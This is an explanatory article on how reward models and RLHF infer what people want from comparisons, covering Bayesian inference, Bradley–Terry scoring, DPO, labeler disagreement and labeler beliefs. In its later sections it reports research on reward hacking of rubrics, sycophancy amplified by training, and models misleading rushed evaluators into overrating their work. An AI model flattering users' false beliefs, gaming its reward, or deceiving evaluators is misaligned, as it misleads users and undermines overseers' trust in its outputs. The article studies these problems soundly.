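# How learned systems infer human intentions from feedback and cooperative communication

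## What it means to infer an intention from feedback

Inferring an intention from feedback means using a person's response to an AI system, such as a choice between two answers, a correction, an order or an explanation, to work out what that person wanted. Developers of robots and language models depend on such inferences because they can rarely write down what people want in a form that a machine can optimise. Philosophers and psychologists study the related problem of how people recognise what a speaker means.

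It can be hard to tell what someone wants from a single judgment. A company pays a labeler, a person who compares or rates a system's outputs to produce training data, to read pairs of answers from a chatbot. One user has asked why the leaves of his potted basil are turning yellow. The first answer is two sentences long and gives overwatering as the cause. The second is five paragraphs long, with nine possible causes, one of them wrong, and a warning that the plant may die within days. The labeler picks the first. She may have wanted a short answer, noticed the mistake in the second, or disliked its alarming tone. She may also have thought both answers were poor, since neither included a question about how often he waters the plant, and picked the less bad one. The training data will record only which answer she picked.

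### Preferences, instructions and intentions

The labeler's click most directly shows a preference for the short answer over the long one. An instruction is a request put into words, such as "Answer in under fifty words." An intention is a commitment to a course of action. The user who asked about the basil has decided to save it and plans to do something about it this evening. He may also prefer dry weather tomorrow, but he cannot intend it, because a person can intend only what he can do, or at least thinks he can do.

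A person's instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences can differ in practice, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats them as separate targets for an AI system. It uses King Midas to show why following instructions is not enough. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Similarly, a chatbot given a fifty-word limit could obey it by stopping mid-sentence at the forty-ninth word. The paper argues that closing this "instruction-intention gap" may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. Even if a system infers the intention correctly, that intention may be misinformed or harmful.

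*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about these but not what an AI system should aim at. It also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. For example, a labeler who is a keen gardener might judge the shorter of two answers about gardening to be better chatbot writing but enjoy the longer one more.

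Two further notions involve other people. A communicative intention, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, is a speaker's intention to produce an effect in a hearer partly through the hearer's recognising that intention. A user who replies "That was a lot to read" intends the next answer to be shorter, and expects the system to shorten it because it recognises that he wants this. A user who closes the window halfway through an answer gives similar evidence of impatience but isn't trying to communicate it. Two or more agents have a shared intention when they intend to do something together, not merely side by side. Two flatmates who repot a basil plant, one holding the stem while the other packs the soil, have a shared intention, whereas two strangers who water their own plants on the same windowsill do not, even if they keep out of each other's way. Later sections discuss the philosopher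 Michael Bratman's conditions for shared intention.

### From a click to a trained system

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or words; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number that represents how much the person wants it. Nobody has a reward function for good advice about basil, for example. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that defining a valid reward function can be as hard as solving the problem, and that a true one may not exist when the judgment is a matter of taste.

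Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that predicts such a number for a response. They usually train it on people's comparisons of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. The labeler's click affects the policy through the reward model, so if the reward model has learned the wrong thing from clicks like hers, training pushes the policy towards the same error in conversations she will never see.

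Length is a good place to look for such errors. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, people chose slightly longer answers on average, but the relation was weak, and length alone could not separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Reward models do not always give length the same small weight. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests them on school mathematics problems, where a correct answer stays correct whether it is terse or padded. The padded answers averaged 477 words. DeBERTa, an older reward model, rewarded the padding, while state-of-the-art models could overcorrect and penalise it. A model that penalises length would mark down the basil answer for its five paragraphs, even if every labeler had objected to the mistake.

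### Bayes' rule

There is a standard way to say how far a signal should move a learner's beliefs. Belief about the goal after a signal is proportional to prior belief in that goal times the probability that a person with that goal would send the signal. In symbols, with g for the goal and s for the signal:

P(g | s) = P(g) × P(s | g) / Σ P(g′) × P(s | g′)

The denominator sums over every goal g′ under consideration, so that the probabilities of the goals add up to one. The likelihood, P(s | g), is a model of what the person would do if she wanted g. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the rule to reward functions instead of goals. For the likelihood, the paper uses a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times the option's value.

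Here is the rule applied to the basil answers, with invented numbers.

| What the labeler wanted | Belief before | Chance she picks the short answer | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.41 |
| A calmer tone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.10 |
| Neither; the less bad of two | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.78, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that the labeler cares about accuracy has risen only from 40 to 41 per cent, because a labeler who cared about brevity or tone would have been about as likely to make the same click. A signal is informative only to the extent that people with different goals would send different signals.

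*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem in robotics. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, but every comparison happens to be between a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model can fit all the answers perfectly by relying on colour, and then rank a small red box above a large blue one. More comparisons of the same sort would not help. A stated reason would, and so would a pair that breaks the link between colour and size. In the labeler's case, the equivalent pair would be a short wrong answer and a long correct one.

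In practice, most systems do not keep anything like the table's last column. Jeon and colleagues note that full Bayesian inference over reward functions is often intractable, and much work keeps only the single reward function that best fits the data. This discards the uncertainty about what the labeler wanted without resolving it.

### How the question shapes the answer

The likelihoods in the table also depend on what the company told the labeler to do. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a comparison task with four possible answers: A, B, a tie, and "Both bad / cannot judge". Annotators were told to put correctness first and to consider length or politeness only when the answers were otherwise equal. Under those rules, a click on the short basil answer is decent evidence that the labeler saw the mistake. A labeler who thought both answers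 were bad would have chosen "Both bad / cannot judge", so the likelihood in the table's fourth row would be close to zero.

Without such a button, the ambiguity can be impossible to remove, however many people take part. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous forced choices. Suppose labelers split evenly over the basil pair. Each of them may waver and choose differently on another day. Half may firmly want short answers and half firmly want long ones. Or perhaps nobody prefers either, and the form made them guess. All three cases produce the same data, but the first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for tailoring answers to the person, and the third for asking something else.

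The proof describes each comparison by three quantities: the average direction of preference, μ, which runs from −1 to +1; persistent disagreement, τ, which is the variance between people's settled leanings; and α, the share of responses that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it. Forced choices determine only μ. They are consistent with any α up to 1 − |μ| and, for a given α, any τ up to 1 − α − μ². If responses split evenly, μ is zero, so α and τ could each be anywhere from 0 to 1, as long as their sum does not exceed 1.

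Adding an option to abstain to the procedure reveals α directly. Asking the same people twice reveals τ, because the rate at which different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with herself by exactly τ/2. Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on synthetic data, and they assume that a person with no preference is equally likely to choose either answer. That assumption favors forced choice, because even μ becomes unreliable if people without a preference tend to click on the left-hand answer.

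Real people sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. Verdicts of "slightly better" were so unstable that the study used only the "much better" ones for its tests. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to set the likelihoods in the table well below one.

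### Three ways to read feedback

On this first reading, the labeler's click is evidence. The labeler's wants caused it, so a learner can reason back from the click to those wants, whether or not anyone meant to inform the learner. Jeon and colleagues observe that people "leak" information about what they want all the time. If someone switches a robot off in a panic when they could have let it carry on, the robot should conclude that what it was about to do was bad. Shoes lined up by the door are also evidence, because someone arranged them that way. In each case, the method is to ask which options the person had and translate each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The learner may be wrong about the options, because nobody listed them.

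Labelers also reveal information without meaning to. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs annotators' choices with a record of how they read. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the annotator's gaze focused on a bizarre remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, in the answer they later chose. The gaze may be a clue to the decision, but the annotator wasn't using it to communicate with anyone.

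On the second reading, feedback is a message that the person chose for what it would convey. The same behaviour can then support a different conclusion. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches a woman walk to her goal and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, she is equally likely to take either when she is thinking only of getting there, but she deliberately crosses the grass when she is teaching the robot. She never steps on forbidden grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal learner, which assumes her behaviour is aimed only at the task, should put the chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. A pragmatic learner, which assumes she chose her route to inform it, should be certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty would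 be a serious mistake if she was not thinking about the robot at all.

On the second reading, the learner must therefore represent both what the person wants and what she expects the learner to conclude. She can make far more use of this with words than with a click. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) models a speaker who picks an utterance for the reward function it will convey to a listener. In its simulations, instructions worked best when speaker and listener faced one known situation, and descriptions worked best when the listener would face many. For example, the instruction "Answer in under fifty words" would be enough for the basil question, while the description "I read these on my phone with wet hands" would also help with next month's questions.

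On the third reading, feedback is part of a joint activity in which the learner also acts. Metz and colleagues hold that effective teaching requires the learner to communicate back to the teacher. Ordinary comparison labeling doesn't allow for this, because the labeler just judges one pair after another. Milli and Dragan describe a formal setting that does, the assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. This gives the person a reason to make her wishes clear and rewards the machine for learning them.

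People can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching captures some aspects of a task better than others. The usual remedy is to make them try again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead had a robot ask about the aspects that earlier teaching had left unclear, and explain with each question what to attend to. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when questions were few. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the reward function that the robot recovered, and each made the other more effective.

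A chatbot that worked this way would show the basil labeler a short answer with a mistake in it beside a long correct one, and tell her that the question was about accuracy. It would have to track its own uncertainty and what she was likely to overlook, neither of which the first reading required. This would still fall short of what the flatmates have. The robot picks useful questions because its designers gave it a procedure for reducing uncertainty about a reward function, and a system could follow such a procedure without sharing an intention with the person who answers.

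## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model uses comparisons like the basil labeler's to score answers that no labeler has judged. If several people judged the same answers, developers first combine their judgments, for instance by majority, as Coyne describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

### Fitting the scores

Before labelers see its answers, the language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents and then, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers to sample prompts. After this training, the model produces two responses to each prompt, a labeler picks one, and the developers store the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses.

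The reward model is usually a language model too. As Lambert describes, developers add a small layer at the end of the network that turns its internal state into a single number. The network takes the prompt and one response at a time, so it scores the two basil answers separately.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

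Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose each response half the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that they will choose A 73 per cent of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88 per cent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives the value of each response with some random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. This is the Boltzmann-rational model described earlier, with two options and a constant of one. The next section discusses *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which varies that constant.

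Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The standard loss for one comparison, using natural logarithms, is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network currently gives the short basil answer a 2 and the long one a 1. It therefore gives a 73 per cent probability to the labeler's choice, the short answer, and the loss is 0.31. If she had clicked on the long answer, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, and surprising clicks have more effect. The push on the score difference is proportional to the probability the network gave the option she didn't pick, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

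The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both basil answers would leave every prediction and every loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because both predict the same choices and lead to the same policy. Developers can fix this amount by convention, for example by making the scores average zero. But if a basil answer gets a 5 and an answer about tax returns gets a 3, the comparisons don't show that the basil answer is better.

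The scale also has no point that means "good enough". A labeler who thought both basil answers were poor could produce the same one-point difference as a labeler who thought both were excellent.

### From scores to a policy

A policy that simply chased the highest score would soon produce text unlike anything the labelers had judged. Developers therefore train it to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

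average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the ratio of the probability the policy gives a response to the probability the starting model gives it, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own responses. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from giving one high-scoring answer over and over.

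In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the short basil answer or the long one, and the short one scores one point higher. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the short answer 73 per cent of the time, which is also how often labelers would be expected to choose it, given the scores. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 22,000 to one, so the chatbot almost always gives the answer that labelers would choose only 73 per cent of the time. In practice, training only approximates this policy, because nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible response.

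In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained two base models on two sets of feedback with two methods, and measured how each resulting model balanced telling the truth against sparing someone's feelings. The balance appeared to depend more on the base model than on the feedback or the method, so a chatbot's tact may be poor evidence of what its labelers wanted.

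Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences, and the early RLHF papers on language models that followed it, trained a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without one. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from how far the policy has moved:

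r(A) − r(B) = β log [π(A) / π₀(A)] − β log [π(B) / π₀(B)]

Here π is the policy's probability for a response and π₀ is the starting model's. The rescaling factor would be impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' scores. Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. If training has tripled the probability of the short basil answer and halved that of the long one, and β is 0.5, the implied score difference is 0.5 × log 6, or about 0.9, which predicts that 71 per cent of choices will go to the short answer.

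In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found the method at least as good as the usual reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. It is simpler and needs less computation, but it makes the same inference about people, fitting the policy to their choices as though one set of scores lay behind them.

### When labelers disagree

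Often no single set of scores fits every labeler. Suppose that 60 per cent of labelers always want a short answer and 40 per cent always want a detailed one. The best-fitting reward model matches those shares by scoring the short answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the detailed one. One person with a weak preference for short answers, who picks them six times in ten, would produce the same difference. Saravanan and colleagues' proof about forced choices implies that the data cannot distinguish these cases. The policy is then trained on a mild preference that, in the first case, none of the labelers has.

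The policy may turn a mild preference for the short answer into a strong one. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the short answer 98 per cent of the time, so the people who wanted detail hardly ever get it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning something that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Here the hidden context is the labeler's identity, but it could also be the labeler's mood or which of two sets of instructions they had. The paper proves that, with unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over the alternatives.

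The rule can give surprising results when there are more than two answers. For example, a third basil answer might be detailed but contain a careless mistake. The 60 per cent might then rank the answers short, detailed, careless, while the 40 per cent rank them detailed, careless, short.

| Answer | Chosen over the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% over detailed, 60% over careless | 60% |
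| Detailed | 40% over short, 100% over careless | 70% |
| Careless | 40% over short, 0% over detailed | 20% |

The detailed answer now scores highest, although most labelers still prefer the short one. Adding the careless answer, which nobody ranks first, has reversed the order of the other two. The majority could make the short answer win by falsely claiming to prefer the careless answer to the detailed one, which would lower the detailed answer's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers in general have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

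Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the paper's example, a company training a chatbot to advise students on college admissions asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80 per cent of the students are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, a loss of 1, while for the rest it is worth 10. (The 1 and the 10 are invented.) On average, the information is worth 1.2 per student. But four in five choose the answer without it, so the answer that mentions the grant scores 1.39 points less. The paper proves that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these, however many there are. The scores do put responses in the same order as their average values when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as ordinary carelessness might.

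Whether pooling is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. On Coyne's account, labelers may be standing in for the developers, in which case the 40 per cent who want detail are either right or wrong about what the developers would say. If the labels are evidence of what the public wants, the 60–40 split is the finding, and the developers should preserve it. Labelers might also have some authority as a representative sample of the public. In that case, choosing between majority rule and some other procedure requires a moral argument, which a loss function can't provide.

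One remedy is to have the reward model output a spread of possible scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some comparisons concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which were which. They then tested the approach on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1 per cent of cases. Ranking answers by the low end of their spread cut this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The spread shows where people's standards conflict, but developers still have to find out why.

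### Length, agreement and other signs of approval

Even labelers who agree may favour answers that share an incidental feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open-source reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, labelers chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The lists may have been clearer, or the most knowledgeable writers may have happened to use them. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices can lower its loss by rewarding lists.

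To separate such features from quality, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer without the feature, so that both versions in a pair were its rewrites. Reward models and language models acting as judges favoured the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. Across five features, their choices contradicted the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, the features correlated positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

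The direction of the error can change as developers try to correct it. *One Bias After Another*, as the previous section noted, found that newer reward models penalise length. It also found a penalty for admitting doubt. When a correct answer opened with words such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average. This penalty could teach a chatbot to hide its doubt even when the doubt is justified, as it is when the chatbot cannot see the basil plant.

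Agreement with the user is harder to correct. If the basil's owner had added, "I think it needs more water," an answer that agreed would be pleasant to read but would kill the plant. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on questions where each had ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's answer in between 24 and 63 per cent of cases. A simple correction to the networks' internal representations couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

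Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how the problem grows during training. They compare the average score of responses that endorse a user's false belief with the average score of responses that correct it. If endorsement scores higher, light optimisation makes it more common, by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p) × the gap in average score

where p is how often the starting model already endorses the belief. A model that never does so has nothing to amplify. At p = 0.5 the effect is at its largest.

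They measured the gap by generating 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scoring them with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

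The gap comes from labelers' choices, but labelers don't necessarily value agreement above truth. They may find the agreeable answer kinder or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. For example, if the basil's owner did the labeling, he would probably reward the advice to water it.

They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement on prompts that contain a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. This would require reliably detecting both false beliefs and agreement, and they have not tested the exact correction in training. Correcting one bias may also push the policy toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy that learned to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or agreement also increased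 the other.

### Reward models that give reasons

Because a single score doesn't show what raised it, some developers use rubric-based training, in which each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, written in advance. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case the answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

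A rubric for the basil question might give points for mentioning drainage, light, pests and overwatering. The five-paragraph answer would score very well despite its mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with medical questions. They trained a model against rubrics, using a strong checker, and had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

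On a seven-point scale, the answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. In the rubrics the study analysed, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The judges were language models, so the scores they gave without the rubric aren't conclusive evidence of quality, but it is hard to see why a patient would want less factually correct answers.

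Rubrics that a model writes from the question alone have another weakness. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that they could miss the differences between the actual answers. In one system that paired a rubric writer with a judge, the judge did better by itself.

Generative reward models write an assessment of the answers in ordinary language before giving a verdict, so researchers can check whether the assessment resembles a person's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took comparisons for which human experts had explained their choices, broke each explanation into separate points, and counted how many of those points a model's own reasons matched. The best of 19 models matched only about 40 per cent.

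Models could make similar choices for very different reasons. One prompt asked for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second of two sets, partly because the first broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second set and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but gave none of those reasons. It praised the emoji and credited the second set for a heading that labeled the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

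When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only to match people's verdicts, its share of reasons matching the experts' fell from 25 to 21 per cent, and it increasingly praised one answer without comparing it to the other. When they also rewarded it for matching the experts' reasons, the share rose to 37 per cent, and it predicted verdicts better on two standard tests. On creative writing, with different annotators, the share rose only from 24 to 25 per cent. The model had learned more about what those experts look for in the kinds of answers they had explained, but rather little about how people judge other kinds of writing.

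A judge model can also give a coherent explanation for a wrong verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) examined cases in which a judge model disagreed with the human label. About two thirds of its explanations still supported its verdict, and they covered less of the human reasoning than its explanations for correct verdicts did. *R-Align* (2026) uses a second model to check whether an explanation captures the expert's decisive reasons or whether the verdict may have been a lucky guess.

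Both checks use the human explanation as the standard, but that explanation may not give the real reason for the choice. A labeler who chose the short basil answer because she was tired of reading might well write that the other answer contained a mistake.

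## What reward learning assumes about the person giving feedback

If a tired labeler picks the short basil answer because it is quick to read, training will still raise that answer's score. The Bradley–Terry loss treats every choice as the result of how much the person values each answer, plus random error. Any method that infers goals from behaviour needs a model of how goals produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name the three most common models: people act optimally, people are Boltzmann-rational, or people maximise causal entropy, which extends the Boltzmann idea to sequences of actions. They add that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

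### How reliably people choose what they want

The general Boltzmann-rational formula gives the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C:

P(c | r, C) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The constant β, which is unrelated to the β in the previous section's drift penalty, measures how reliably the person picks the option she values more. When β is 0, she chooses at random. If one basil answer is worth a point more to her than the other, her chance of picking it is 73 per cent in the Bradley–Terry model, 62 per cent when β is 0.5, and 95 per cent when β is 3. As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a strict constraint that the option she picked must be worth at least as much to her as every other.

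Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for a good enough option. If the learner knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula gives the distribution over those choices that assumes the least beyond that. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

Choices alone cannot determine both β and the scores, because doubling β and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Developers usually fix β at one value for every labeler and question, which assumes that everyone is equally reliable about everything. This approach also treats mistakes as random, but some are systematic. Horter and colleagues give the example of Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she is a bank teller. The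 first cannot be more probable, because every activist bank teller is a bank teller. Collecting more of these judgments would only increase a reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Their remedy is to let β vary from one judgment to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a choice, and the formula β = σ(k(θ − D)) turns that estimate into a weight. The weight is one half when D equals θ, and k sets how sharply it falls as D rises. D is estimated for the option the person picked, so someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps her full weight. In tests where simulated labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four, a model trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the ordinary way, with no loss on unrelated tasks. Researchers could identify a better answer to the questions in those tests, but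 for the basil pair, someone would first have to decide whether a liking for short answers is a bias or a preference.

### What else the person could have done

The formula also needs a list of the options the person could choose from. Jeon and colleagues call any behaviour that fits the formula a reward-rational choice, and they specify the options for each kind of feedback.

| Feedback | The person's options | What each option means for the robot |
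|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours she sees | Each stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every path she could have taken | Each stands for itself |
| Correction by hand | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction that would make sense there | Any path consistent with the words, all equally likely |

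The paper illustrates the difference with a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person compares two paths to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. Her choice is evidence that she wants the robot to stay off the rug, but not that she wants it to reach the goal, because both paths end there. If she demonstrates the same path herself, the robot can infer both, since she could have walked anywhere in the room.

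That extra information depends on guessing her options correctly. If she never noticed the gap between the rug and the wall, walking across the rug isn't evidence that she likes walking on it.

### What a labeler thinks the system can do

A basil answer is complete when the labeler judges it. With robots and self-driving cars, labelers often judge a short clip, and what would happen after the clip ends may matter more than anything in it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, compare three accounts of what people judge in such a clip. All three have the same outer form:

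P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(β × [value of clip 1 − value of clip 2])

| Model | Value of a clip |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σ γᵗ r(t) |
| Regret | Σ γᵗ A*(s, a) |
| Belief-based | Σ γᵗ Aᵇ(s, a) |

Each sum runs over the steps t of the clip. The reward at a step is r(t), the situation is s, the action is a, and γ is a discount that makes later steps count for less. A is the advantage, which is the expected gain or loss from taking an action now instead of doing what some policy would do, if the system follows that policy afterward. For A*, the policy is the best possible one, so the best action has an advantage of zero. Any worse action has a negative advantage, and the size of that negative number is the action's regret. For Aᵇ, the policy is the one that the labeler believes the system will follow after training.

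Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff edge, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. If the car makes quick progress on the cliff road without an accident, the summed-reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer that clip, because only what happened in the clip counts. The regret model predicts the same choice, because a perfect driver would take the cliff road. But a labeler who expects the car to make mistakes would choose the inland road. If a labeler overestimates the car's ability and chooses the cliff road, her feedback may help train a car that takes that road and drives off the cliff.

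Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a small grid with cliffs, where the agent moved at random some fraction of the time. When the agent never moved at random, labels from simulated labelers who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labelers who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, labels from labelers who underestimated the randomness led to −8.45, and accurate labelers' labels led to −7.36. But when a tenth of its moves were random, labels that assumed perfect play led to a higher return than accurate labels, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

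They then tested whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs. They recruited 259 participants to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car overtake safely and obey the traffic laws, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers dropped eight at random to make three groups of 46.

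The groups' choices differed (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen the competent drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis included only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence.

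Watching a crash could make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Participants did write more worried comments about the car's skills after the crash video, so the video changed their opinion of the car, but this doesn't show that the changed opinion changed their choices. Even so, Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labelers a representative sample of what the system currently does before collecting judgments, which takes little effort. The sample has to be representative because picking clips that hide the system's failures would manipulate the labelers.

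### Seeing only part of what happened

Labelers can also be wrong about what a system has just done. In a 2017 experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes they approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as feedback on the behaviour the person believed she saw. If developers know that she thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval is good evidence that she wants it to hold the ball, but no evidence that she wants it to hover in front of it.

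In this model, a person judges behaviour by its features, and each feature has a weight that reflects how much she likes it. Her feedback is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The true value of the behaviour is the same sum, calculated with how strongly each feature is actually present. Developers who know her beliefs can solve for the weights, much as one solves simultaneous equations, and then use them to calculate the behaviour's true value.

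Feedback sometimes provides too few equations to determine how much the person giving it values each feature. Suppose she always believes that a hand at the ball is also holding it. Developers can then learn only the sum of two weights from her feedback, one for being at the ball and one for holding it, so they cannot work out how much she values an empty hand at the ball. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about what she observes vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

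Developers can't write down the labeler's beliefs exactly because they don't have a list of the features people use to judge things. The paper shows that a broader model is enough if it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the exact one could, and suggests adapting a large pretrained model for this. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion. The problem also arises in practice with language models. Lang and Forré cite a study in which models misled people who had little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. A labeler who reads two of the five paragraphs about basil is likewise judging the answer partly by what she imagines the other three say.

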